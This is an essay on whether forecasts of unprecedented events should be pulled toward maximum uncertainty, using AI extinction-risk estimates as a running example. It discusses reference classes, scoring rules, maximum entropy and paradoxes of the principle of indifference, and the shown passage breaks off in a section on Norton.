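# Does the unprecedentedness of a situation justify pulling forecasts toward maximum uncertainty?

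## Forecasts, reference classes and what counts as maximum uncertainty

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how likely a forecaster thinks an event is. To judge a driver's risk of an accident, insurers mostly start with how often similar drivers have had one and adjust from there. This method is hard to apply when no similar case exists, or when people cannot agree which cases are similar. Some forecasters think they should then move toward maximum uncertainty, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. Others use a broader set of past cases, reason from causes and trends, or decline to give a number.

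People have given all four responses to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander states the rule behind the answer 50%, which is that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it even odds. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" Alexander thinks he knows more than that about AI, and his own figure is 33%. He uses the rule against the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody can foresee the effects of so radical a technology and then called extinction a "distant possibility". Alexander objects that a low number needs its own argument, because ignorance alone would give 50%.

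The low number usually comes from history. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander presents this argument, then counters it with another record. About a dozen times, a more intelligent species has arisen from an older one, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and each time the older species disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100%. This comparison is imprecise, since an ancestral species can evolve into its descendants without being killed off by them, but it is hard to say why inventions are the better comparison.

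Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built his figure from causes. He split the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He put 65% on powerful, goal-directed AI systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% on strong incentives to build them, and 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. Those three multiply to about 21%, and the remaining premises bring the total down to about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%. (His question was whether AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, which is broader than extinction.)

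Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use any figure for this risk. They say forecasters have neither relevant past cases nor a tested theory to work from, so the published estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly objects to an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the risk is above 10% within a decade, because the percentage adds scientific authority to a claim without data behind it.

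Published estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in a late 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (a person with a top accuracy record in past forecasting tournaments) gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% and called that a "wild guess". The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies. A reader cannot tell from a bare 50% whether it expresses ignorance or the result of weighing a long argument, and new evidence should change the two very differently.

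### Base rates and the reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and the base rate is how often the event happened within that set. The forecasting textbook chapter *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) gives the example of estimating, in November 2021, whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run to the end, or 84%. Excluding the terms that ended before the point Biden had reached gives 49 of 53, or 92%. Mortality tables for a 78-year-old man give 85%. A forecaster could use any of these three classes without going far wrong.

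For other questions, the forecast depends heavily on the reference class. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* gives the example of estimating, early in the Covid pandemic, the chance of a year with inflation above 5%. Inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, or about 20%, but in none of the previous 30. A forecaster who is free to define the class can get almost any answer. The textbook chapter cites an article from the 2016 US election that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance by placing him in the class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", a definition that already assumed he would lose.

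Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) define it for a case that belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, when the event has a different frequency in each. In their stock example, 99% of the people in the stands at a rodeo did not pay, compared with 10% of the Boy Scouts there and 33% of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout present. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which class is used, and the narrowest class, which would seem the best, contains only Alfred.

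In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the problem arise in all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probabilities as frequencies and as personal degrees of belief. A forecaster who reports a degree of belief about Alfred still has to base it on something, and the candidates are the same three percentages.

Roth and Tolbert separate this individual problem, which concerns a single forecast, from the reference class problem at scale, which concerns a method that produces thousands of forecasts. They show that data can resolve the problem at scale. Suppose two models predict which hospital patients will return within weeks, and they often disagree. Among the patients for whom one model's estimate is more than five points above the other's, the actual rate of return cannot match both models' averages. At least one model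 is therefore wrong for that group, and the hospital can correct it. Each correction lowers the model's error, so the process must end. In their worked example, it takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records to bring the two models within five points of each other for 95% of patients.

This kind of check can't help with Alfred or with a single forecast about extinction, but it can help with a policy. "Move every forecast of a novel event halfway to 50%" produces many forecasts, so anyone with enough resolved questions can check whether it does better than leaving the forecasts alone.

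### Three senses of "unprecedented"

People who call something unprecedented may mean that the event has never happened. Before 1974, no US president had resigned, but the situation was ordinary because dozens had served and each could have done so. A forecaster can count those opportunities and use a rule such as Laplace's rule of succession to estimate a small probability above zero.

They may instead mean that the situation is new, even if the event is familiar. High inflation had occurred many times before 2020, but never in a modern economy coming out of a global shutdown. Beck's test for leaving a base rate is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. He admits that he stuck too closely to the base rate and missed the surge in inflation after the shutdown.

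Calling a situation unprecedented may also mean that people don't agree on which reference class fits it, usually because too many could apply. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the prospect, in 2015, of Greece leaving the euro. No country had done so, but an exit could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

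An event can be unprecedented in one of these three senses but not the others, and definitions that combine them cause confusion. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) presents a benchmark of hard questions with a category for events "with no historical analogue that admit no defensible base rate", as if an event without an analogue must also lack a base rate. One of its examples is the first binding AI-safety treaty between two major powers, but arms-control treaties are an obvious starting point for estimating a base rate. Extinction from AI is unprecedented in all three senses, which is partly why estimates of its probability differ so much.

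What a forecaster should do also depends on which sense applies. A changed situation is a reason to trust the old frequency less, which affects how far the forecast should move. When people disagree over the reference class, it is unclear what the forecast should move toward.

### What maximum uncertainty means

The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is minus the sum of each pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ, in bits. On a yes-or-no question, maximum uncertainty therefore means a forecast of 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit; a forecast of 10% has about 0.47 bits. The 50% forecast is the ignorance prior, the probability to assign before any evidence comes in.

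Uncertainty, measured as entropy, is highest when each of n possible outcomes has probability 1/n. That means 25% each for four outcomes but 1% each for a hundred, so the maximum-uncertainty forecast depends on how the forecaster lists the outcomes. This method also assumes that all the outcomes can be listed. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risks from the most advanced AI, argues that for such systems not all the relevant events can be conceived, a condition that the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty. A forecaster can add an entry for "something else", but giving it an equal share would be arbitrary.

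For a quantity, such as the year in which AI first matches people at nearly all mental work, the counterpart of a 50% forecast is a wide distribution. Giving 50% to each date does not work, because a person who gives 50% to both "by 2040" and "by 2060" leaves no probability for the years in between. Forecasters also cannot spread probability evenly over an endless range of years, since each year's share would be zero. In practice they choose a range and a shape, for example by widening an interval of 2030 to 2040 into one of 2028 to 2100, and two equally ignorant people may widen it differently.

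### Scoring a forecast, and when a pull toward ignorance pays

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecaster may still not be useful. If 30% of the events in a set happen, someone who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the likelier events from the less likely ones.

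Scoring rules also reward telling the likely from the unlikely. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what occurred. A forecast of 10% scores 0.11 if the event doesn't happen and 2.30 if it does, while 50% scores 0.69 either way. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a forecaster who says 0% and sees the event happen gets an infinite log penalty, which no later success can offset. Under both rules, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

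The pull toward ignorance replaces a forecast p with

(1 − w)p + w·u

where u is the ignorance prior and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. With p at 10% and u at 50%, a strength of 0.5 gives 30% and a strength of 1 gives 50%. For a quantity, p and u stand for whole distributions and the formula mixes them. Two separate choices go into it: w settles how far the forecast moves, and u settles toward what. Someone who prefers a broad base rate to 50% can use the same formula with that base rate in place of u.

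Whether the move pays depends on how often such events really happen. Call that frequency f. A forecast of q then has an expected Brier score of f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q², since the event happens with probability f and fails to happen otherwise. Multiplying out gives q² − 2fq + f, which is the same as

(q − f)² + f(1 − f).

The term f(1 − f) does not depend on the forecast q, so of two forecasts, the one nearer to f scores better. The break-even value of f is halfway between them. Replacing 10% with 50% improves the score only if such events happen more than 30% of the time. Replacing 10% with 30% improves it if they happen more than 20% of the time.

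The table gives the frequency above which each move improves the expected log score. These thresholds don't follow the simple midpoint rule.

| Move | Break-even, Brier score | Break-even, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 10% to 50% | 30% | 26.8% |
| 1% to 25.5% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| 1% to 50% | 25.5% | 14.9% |

If a forecaster gives novel events a 10% chance, they have to happen more than 30% of the time before a flat 50% would have been the better forecast. The log score penalizes confident misses more heavily, which lowers this threshold, most of all for very small forecasts. A slight pull toward 50% can help with a much smaller error. As the weight w on 50% shrinks, the break-even frequency falls toward the original forecast p, so a small enough pull improves the score if the events are even a little more common than the forecaster thinks. If p is 10% and the true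 frequency is 15%, the best w is (15 − 10)/(50 − 10), or one eighth.

The argument so far depends heavily on f, which is itself a base rate: how often events happen when forecasters have called them unprecedented and given them a probability of about p. We can measure f. If the true frequency is 10%, a forecaster who stayed at 10% has a 95% chance of outscoring one who moved to 30% over about forty independent questions. But a frequency measured on elections and wars may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it does, arguing that skill at predicting elections would give nobody reason to believe the same forecaster about an alien landing.

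A track record can show that a forecaster who says 30% should have said 10%, but it also cannot show that one who says 1% should have said one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. For the other to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

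## The case for moving toward an even spread of probability

Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, credits James Bernoulli in 1713 with the idea that someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should give them equal probabilities. He notes that most people associate it with Laplace, who wrote a century later. The idea works well for dice and cards, which people make symmetrical on purpose. It is less help to most forecasters of novel events, who know enough to rule out an equal split but too little to settle the probabilities.

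### Maximum entropy and Williamson's three norms

The physicist Edwin Jaynes extended the old rule to partial knowledge in 1957. Under his maximum entropy principle, a forecaster picks the probability distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit what she knows. Jaynes's usual example is a die whose throws average 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5. Many distributions have that average, and in the one with the highest entropy, the probabilities rise steadily from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six. If she knew nothing about the die, the same procedure would give each face one sixth.

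The entropy of a yes-or-no forecast, measured with natural logarithms to match the units of the log score, is 0.69 at 50%, 0.61 at 30% and 0.10 at 2%. It equals the expected log score of a forecaster who reports the true probability.

The philosopher Jon Williamson built a theory of belief, objective Bayesianism, around Jaynes's principle. Landes and Williamson (2013) state its three norms in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*. The probability norm is that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, so a person who gives rain 30% should give no rain 70%. The calibration norm is that beliefs should fit the evidence about chances, or physical probabilities, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. If the evidence shows only that a chance lies in some range, the belief should lie in that range too. The equivocation norm is that, within those limits, beliefs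 should stay close to an even spread and be no more extreme than the evidence demands.

Landes and Williamson ask only for beliefs that are "sufficiently" even because there may be no most even one. If a person knows only that a coin favours tails, her evidence allows any probability of tails above 50%. None of these is the closest to 50%, so she can pick any that is near enough.

An even spread of probability applies only where the evidence permits it. Scott Alexander's rule that total uncertainty means 50% is the special case in which the evidence excludes nothing. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, distinguishes three versions of the principle. The weakest applies to people with no evidence, and a stronger one to people whose evidence supports every possibility equally. He defends the strongest, which applies whenever an even spread is compatible with the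 evidence, and so also covers people who know quite a lot. Under this version, someone who knows that a chance lies between 40% and 95% should say 50%, although most of that range is higher.

### The worst-case theorem

A result in decision theory supports choosing the forecast with the highest entropy. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, trace it to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. They describe a game in which a forecaster announces probabilities and an opponent called Nature then picks the true chances from the set that the evidence allows, trying to make the forecaster's expected log score as bad as possible. If the set includes its boundary and every mixture of its members, the forecast with the best worst-case expected score is the member with the highest entropy.

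The proof is short for a yes-or-no event. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance f of an event is between 2% and 30%, and nothing else. If she forecasts q, her expected log score is

−f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q).

For a fixed q, this is a straight line in f with slope ln((1 − q)/q). If q is below 50%, the slope is positive, so the worst chance for her is the highest allowed, 30%. Reporting the true probability gives the best expected log score, so the best forecast against a 30% chance is 30%. Her worst-case score is then 0.61, and any other forecast below 50% has a higher worst-case score. If q is exactly 50%, the line is flat and she scores 0.69 whatever the chance is. If q is above 50%, the slope is negative, the worst chance is 2%, and the score is above 0.69. The forecast with the lowest worst-case score is therefore 30%, the permitted value nearest to one half.

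| Forecast | Expected log score if the chance is 2% | Expected log score if the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 16% | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Lower scores are better, and the 50% forecast scores worse than the 30% forecast at every probability in the range. A cautious forecaster who trusts her range therefore has no reason to move to 50%.

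When the evidence fixes an average, as with the die, Grünwald and Dawid give a different proof. The highest-entropy forecast has the same expected score, about 1.61, against every die that averages 4.5, so the opponent gains nothing by switching between these dice. Any other forecast has a worse expected score against at least one of them.

### One justification for all three norms

Philosophers used to defend the three norms separately, and only their defense of the equivocation norm relied on the worst case. They defended the probability norm with a betting example. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, losing 20 cents either way. For calibration, they argued that a person who keeps betting at odds that differ from the known chance loses money in the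 long run.

Landes and Williamson start with a person who can assign any non-negative numbers to propositions, even numbers that break the rules of probability. They show that the numbers with the lowest worst-case expected loss must be probabilities, must lie in the range the evidence allows, and must have the highest entropy in that range.

The entropy in this proof is more general than Shannon's because it also counts the uncertainty in coarser groupings of the outcomes, which a person can weight in different ways. The weights affect the forecast slightly. In an example with four outcomes, two reasonable weightings give the most likely outcome probabilities of 53.3% and 51.9%. Landes and Williamson prefer Shannon's version because its answer stays the same when the forecaster adds an unrelated question to the list, whereas both of the other figures change.

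Deriving the calibration norm and the even spread from the same argument makes it harder to accept calibration and dismiss the even spread as unfounded. But most people already accept the first two norms for other reasons, while the argument for the even spread still depends entirely on the worst case.

Williamson defends the even spread only as a sensible basis for action. The derivation's mathematics also works if "loss" means inaccuracy instead of harm, which would make an even spread a requirement of seeking the truth. He rejects that reading because it goes beyond the evidence. Someone with no evidence who gives a possibility 0% contradicts nothing she knows. So on his view, a 50% forecast made in ignorance is not a discovery about the event.

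### Pettigrew's accuracy argument

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* that people who have no evidence and spread their belief unevenly risk more inaccuracy than they need to. Suppose a child knows only the names of three election candidates. If he gives each one third, his log score (lower is better) is 1.10 whoever wins. If he gives one of them 50% and the others 25% each, his score could be 1.39. Any uneven spread gives some candidate less than a third, so its worst possible score is worse than 1.10.

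This argument guards against the worst outcome, whereas the worst-case theorem guards against the worst chance. The difference matters once there is evidence, because a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question has the least bad worst outcome whatever the evidence. A forecaster who applied Pettigrew's rule directly to tomorrow's sunrise would therefore say 50%. Pettigrew meant the rule only for the probabilities people hold before they have any evidence.

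Pettigrew has since given up the argument. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021), he objects that guarding only against the worst case is too cautious. Suppose one option pays 1 or very slightly more, and another pays either very slightly less than 1 or 1,000. A person who looks only at the worst case must choose the first. He now thinks that such caution is "certainly not mandatory", and that rational people can put different weights on the best, middle and worst results.

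His new calculations still support the even spread fairly well. With three possibilities, it remains the best choice for anyone who is at least mildly cautious, putting at most a third of the weight on the best case and at least a third on the worst. This holds for every strictly proper score, meaning every score on which reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected result. For people outside those limits, the best forecast is uneven and partly arbitrary, because the calculations don't determine which possibility to single out. Someone who puts two thirds of the weight on the middle case and a sixth on each of the others should give two possibilities about 42% each and the third about 17%. In a simpler version with weights on just the best and worst cases, someone who puts three quarters on the best should give one possibility 75% and the others 12.5% each.

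*Learning is a Risky Business* (Myrvold, 2017) raises a different problem, that the even spread, as Pettigrew formulated it, makes it impossible to learn from experience. Ten tosses of an unfamiliar coin have 1,024 possible sequences. If each is equally likely and the first nine tosses are heads, the two remaining sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails, are still equally likely. The forecast for the tenth toss is therefore still 50%. Williamson's theory avoids this if the nine heads count as evidence about the coin's chance of heads, because the calibration norm then rules out low chances.

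### Why guard against the worst case, and why the log score?

Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should guard against the worst case, and they warn that all rules for doing so have problems. The table shows one. Moving from 16% to 30% improves the score by 0.06 if the chance is 30% and worsens it by 0.17 if the chance is 2%. The move improves the score only if the chance is above about 22%. A forecaster who thinks the low and high ends of the range are equally likely would be giving up accuracy to guard against the high end.

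Suppose a town knows that its yearly chance of a flood is between 2% and 30%, that a temporary barrier costs $1 million, and that a flood without one costs $5 million. At 30% the expected damage is $1.5 million, so a town that guards against the worst case builds the barrier. If the chance is really 2%, the town has spent $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. Guarding against the worst case may be a good policy for a town that could not survive a flood, or for anyone facing an opponent who can choose the probability. It is less convincing for someone who makes hundreds of forecasts and wants good results on average.

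The rule guards against a bad forecasting score rather than a bad outcome, so it is also not a precautionary rule. If the evidence put the chance of a disaster between 70% and 98%, the rule would give 70%, the least alarming figure in that range.

Landes and Williamson derive the log score from four assumptions about the losses of someone who doesn't yet know which decisions her beliefs will affect. She loses nothing by fully believing a truth. The less she believes it, the more she loses. Her loss on a proposition depends only on her belief in that proposition. If two matters are independent, her loss on both together is the sum of the separate losses. The logarithm comes mainly from this last assumption. Independent probabilities multiply, so the loss has to turn multiplication into addition, which only a logarithm does. If two independent events each get 50% and both happen, the log penalties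 are 0.69 each, and the penalty on the 25% for both together is 1.39. With a squared penalty, the separate losses are 0.25 each, which add up to 0.5, but the joint loss is 0.56.

Real losses are often not additive. If a plane can fly on one of its two engines, the failure of one does little harm, but the failure of both does a great deal. Landes and Williamson present the log score as a default, and say that someone who knows her actual losses should use those to minimise her worst case instead.

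For a yes-or-no question, the usual scores lead to the same cautious forecast because they treat the two kinds of error alike. With the Brier score, a range of 2% to 30% again leads to 30%, which has a worst-case expected score of 0.21, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Grünwald and Dawid show that other measures of loss have their own versions of entropy, which need not peak at 50%. If one peaked at 20%, the cautious forecast for the same range would be 20%. So the case for moving toward 50% rather than some other number rests partly on treating the two errors alike, and in forecasts of disasters they may not be equally bad.

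### The Peterson puzzle

Throwing evidence away would be a worse fault in a forecasting rule. Williamson's 2010 book, *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism*, contains an example, taken from the computer scientist Fahiem Bacchus and colleagues, that seems to some readers to show this fault. An agent is sure that Peterson is Scandinavian and gives 20% to his being a Swede and 80% to his being a Norwegian. She also gives 20% to the claim that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, split into 10% for the claim being true and Peterson being a Swede and 10% for it being true and his being a Norwegian. Then she learns that the claim is true.

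Bayesian conditionalisation, the standard method, keeps only the cases in which the claim holds and preserves their proportions. Peterson is a Swede in half of those cases, so this method now gives a 50% probability that he is one. Maximum entropy gives 80%, because the evidence about Scandinavians now fixes the figure. Williamson thinks 80% is right.

Critics reply that if the agent had thought of Peterson as a typical Scandinavian, she would have split the 20% for the claim into 16% for a Swede and 4% for a Norwegian. Her original even split suggests that she had some reason to think him more likely than the average Scandinavian to be Norwegian, perhaps that she met him in Oslo. Moving to 80% ignores that reason.

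In reply to a reader who raised this, Williamson wrote that if someone learns only that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, then 80% is the right default probability that Peterson, a Scandinavian, is Swedish, even without assuming that anyone picked him at random. The rival, subjective view allows almost any initial split of probability, so it can lead that person away from the rational answer.

This reply is good if her initial numbers were arbitrary, but poor if they summed up something she knew. Williamson's theory lets her take the meeting in Oslo into account only if she states it as a constraint on her beliefs. She can't rely on her old numbers to reflect it, because in his theory what she should believe depends only on the evidence she has now. Forecasters often can't state everything they know in that form. Someone who has studied a possible war for months and settled on 10% may be able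 to defend only a range of 2% to 30%. The rule then gives 30%, and it would do the same if she had settled on 3%.

### Spreading belief over chances

In 2015, the philosopher George Masterton proposed spreading belief evenly over the chances that the evidence allows and then taking the average, whereas Williamson spreads belief evenly over outcomes, as far as the evidence allows. For a chance between 2% and 30%, Masterton's method gives the midpoint, 16%. It also allows learning. With the unfamiliar coin, every chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first, and after nine heads in a row the forecast of heads on the next toss is ten elevenths, or 91%, as given by Laplace's rule of succession.

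*Invariant Equivocation* (2016), which develops Masterton's proposal, compares the two rules on a coin that comes from one of three machines. The first makes coins with a chance of heads between 48% and 52%, the second between 54% and 72%, and the third between 68% and 84%. Williamson's rule gives 50% because that is one of the possible chances, and the two machines that favour heads don't change the answer. Masterton's rule gives about two thirds.

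Masterton's original rule similarly ignores how many machines there are of each kind. If there are fifty machines of the kind that strongly favours heads and one of each of the others, the set of possible chances stays the same, so his answer does too. The paper fixes this by weighting each machine equally and averaging the midpoints, which gives about 75%. That answer depends mostly on the number of machines of each kind, which is much closer to a base rate than to ignorance.

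The midpoint has its own weakness, because unrelated questions can change it. Suppose the forecaster with the 2% to 30% range also considers whether it will rain in Paris, about which she knows nothing. Spreading belief evenly over all the joint probabilities of the event and the rain raises her forecast of the event from 16% to about 19%. Williamson's rule still gives 30%. The paper finds no conclusive argument for either rule, but suggests that the centre will suit most cases, because someone estimating a chance would not normally choose the edge of its possible range.

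The disagreement over forecasts of novel events is about how far to move them toward an even spread. Neither rule gives 50% for a range of 2% to 30%. People who prefer sets of probabilities would report the whole range instead of a single number.

### What a new situation leaves in place

The argument supports an even spread within the limits that evidence sets, so the forecast depends mostly on how the forecaster sets them. If she uses Beck's two base rates for inflation above 5%, about 20% and zero, as the limits, Williamson's rule gives 20% and Masterton's gives 10%. If she also includes a far-fetched reference class in which the event happened 60% of the time, Williamson's rule gives 50%. Its result depends on the most extreme class she includes, so a forecaster who assumes that "anything could happen" will get 50%.

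A new situation usually makes only some of the evidence useless. Williamson's figures for a cancer patient can illustrate this, although he uses them to make another point. The patient has a 70% chance of having a certain genetic profile, and people with that profile have an 80% chance of surviving. Nobody knows the chance of survival without it, so her overall chance is between 56% and 86%. An even spread over the unknown part gives her a 50% chance of surviving if she lacks the profile, which adds 15 points to the 56, for a total of 71%. Because she has only a 30% chance of lacking the profile, complete ignorance about survival without it can move the forecast by no more than 30 points.

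If she forgets where the range came from and applies Williamson's rule to the range alone, she gets 56%. The evidence about survival is the same in both calculations, but she lists the genetic profile among the possibilities in only one of them. The puzzle of a factory that makes cubes of unknown size is a purer case of the same problem, because an even spread of probability over lengths is uneven over volumes.

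## Why an even spread depends on how the possibilities are divided

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published the cube factory puzzle in 1989. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and an outsider who knows nothing else about them wants to know the chance that the next cube's side is at most half a foot. If she treats every length as equally likely, the chance is 1/2. If she instead treats every face area between 0 and 1 square foot as equally likely, the chance is 1/4, because a half-foot side gives a face of a quarter of a square foot. If she treats every volume as equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

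The outsider followed the same rule each time, assigning equal probabilities to possibilities when she had no reason to prefer one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this old idea the principle of indifference in 1921. She has no reason to prefer any length, area or volume, so the principle leads her to three incompatible answers about one cube.

Forecasters face the same choice with real quantities. Suppose epidemiologists know only that cases of a new virus double every 2 to 8 days. An even spread over doubling times gives a 1/3 chance that cases double within 4 days. But they could also describe the virus by its doublings per day, which lie between 1/8 and 1/2. An even spread over those rates gives a 2/3 chance of the same outcome.

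### Lists of events, and claims joined together

In Keynes's example, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and splitting the probability evenly gives France 1/3. Merging Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles raises France to 1/2. The probability of an unprecedented event likewise drops from 50% to 1% if a forecaster lists it with 99 alternatives instead of one.

How the possibilities are divided can also change a decision. In an example from *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023), one option pays 8 in the first state of the world and 2 in the second, while the other pays 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the options average 5 and 4, so the first option is better. Splitting the second state into two versions with identical payoffs, and giving all three states equal probability, changes the averages to 4 and 5, so the second option is better.

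The way outcomes are listed matters less as evidence accumulates. Laplace's rule of succession in effect adds one imaginary case of each possible outcome to the real record. If an event has not happened in 50 years and the list is just "happens" and "doesn't happen", the rule gives it a 1 in 52 chance (1.9%) of happening next year. If the event is one of a hundred listed outcomes, the chance is 1 in 150 (0.7%). These estimates differ by a factor of less than 3, down from a factor of 50 before any evidence.

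Giving every unprecedented event a 50% chance also fails when events are combined. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% each to three things happening by 2050: people landing on Mars, a laboratory cloning a mammoth, and astronomers detecting an alien signal. All three happening would also be unprecedented, so the rule gives that 50% too. But if a Mars landing is no more likely than all three events together, it has no chance of happening without the other two. The same is true of the mammoth and the signal, so the four figures are consistent only if either all three events happen or none do. If the events are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%, and the chance of at least one is 87.5%.

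This matters for arguments with many steps. Carlsmith split his argument about AI catastrophe into six premises. Someone who knew nothing about them and gave each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would get 1.6% for the conclusion. Asked only about the conclusion, the same person would say 50%. If the argument instead listed six independent routes to catastrophe, each at 50%, the chance of at least one would be 98%. Moving each step toward 50% out of caution can therefore produce a very confident forecast, and whether that forecast is high or low depends on how someone else laid out the argument.

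### Looking for the right division

Defenders of the principle usually argue that one division is the natural one. Keynes tried to rule out applying it to two lists when one merely splits or merges items on the other, and the statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman suggested using scientific judgment to pick a level of detail. This works well for a die, and fairly well for the days of the week or the teams in a league. But anyone who can say which list is natural already knows something about the subject, and Schwarz notes in *Simplicity and indifference* that the hard part is explaining what makes possibilities similar enough to deserve equal shares.

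Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that in some cases there is no natural way to divide the possibilities. He uses an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises, in which a glass holds water and wine and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2. An even spread over the water-to-wine ratio gives a 1/3 chance that the glass holds at least as much wine as water, while an even spread over the wine-to-water ratio gives 2/3. Because the two descriptions differ only in which liquid is named first, any reason for preferring one ratio would apply equally to the other.

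Jaynes, who proposed the maximum entropy principle, looked for a spread that stays the same when the description changes. Someone who knows nothing about how long a process takes should have the same spread of belief whether she measures it in minutes or seconds. Only a spread that gives every doubling the same probability passes this test, so 1 to 2 minutes is as likely as 2 to 4 or 4 to 8.

Spreading probability evenly over doublings solves more of the problem than critics sometimes acknowledge. For cubes with sides between a quarter of a foot and 1 foot, it gives a 1/2 chance of a side of half a foot or less, whether the outsider starts from length, area or volume. This is because each doubling of length is two doublings of area and three of volume. The method also gives 1/2 for the virus and for the wine. It fails for van Fraassen's factory, whose cubes can be as small as anyone likes,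 because there are infinitely many doublings between 0 and 1 foot. The outsider has to choose a smallest size, and her answer depends on that choice. If she chooses 1/1024 of a foot, nine of the ten doublings lie below half a foot and the chance becomes 90%.

Norton has two objections. The first is that the two descriptions are not perfectly alike, because the person who measures in minutes knows that her number is a sixtieth of the number in seconds. Jaynes could reasonably call that difference too small to matter. The second objection is more serious. The less people know, the more ways there are to redescribe the possibilities without changing their ignorance, and eventually no spread can fit all of those descriptions.

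Suppose a forecaster knows only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. She could equally well describe it by 1 − x or by 1 − √(2x − x²). Both fall from 1 to 0 as x rises, and applying either one twice gives back x. If her spread of probability must stay the same under the first formula, x is as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.8. If it must stay the same under the second, x is as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.4. Both can hold only if there is no chance that x is between 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from numbers other than 0.2 rules out the remaining stretches in the same way, so no spread can meet both requirements.

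She could reply that nobody measures anything by 1 − √(2x − x²). That is a good reply, but it relies on knowing which measures suit the subject. Jaynes conceded in 1973 that von Mises's puzzle leaves too much unspecified for any solution to meet every requirement. He called the lack of a general way to spot such problems a major weakness of statistical practice. Norton points out that the concession is missing from Jaynes's final book.

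Podobnik and Živko (2005) show in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* that requirements of this kind guarantee consistent conclusions only when a person can treat the unknown as a position along a line. Counts of events lack the necessary symmetry until there are plenty of data. When counts are sparse, as with the count of zero for an unprecedented event, Podobnik and Živko suggest that it may be best not to give numbers at all.

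The philosopher Roger White defends the principle differently, arguing that the contradiction arises before anyone assigns a probability. Suppose the evidence about the factory equally supports a side length of "half a foot or less" and one of "more than half a foot", and also equally supports four bands of face area, each a quarter of a square foot wide. The smallest band is the same as "half a foot or less", so "more than half a foot" has exactly as much support as the second band alone, even though it also includes the third and fourth. White thinks this is absurd and concludes that at least one of the judgments of equal support must be wrong, rather than the principle. His argument clears the principle of contradiction, but the outsider still has to work out which of her judgments was mistaken.

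### Norton's state of ignorance

Norton accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd. He thinks that a completely ignorant person believes a claim exactly as much as she believes each of its parts, and that the mistake is to represent her state by a probability.

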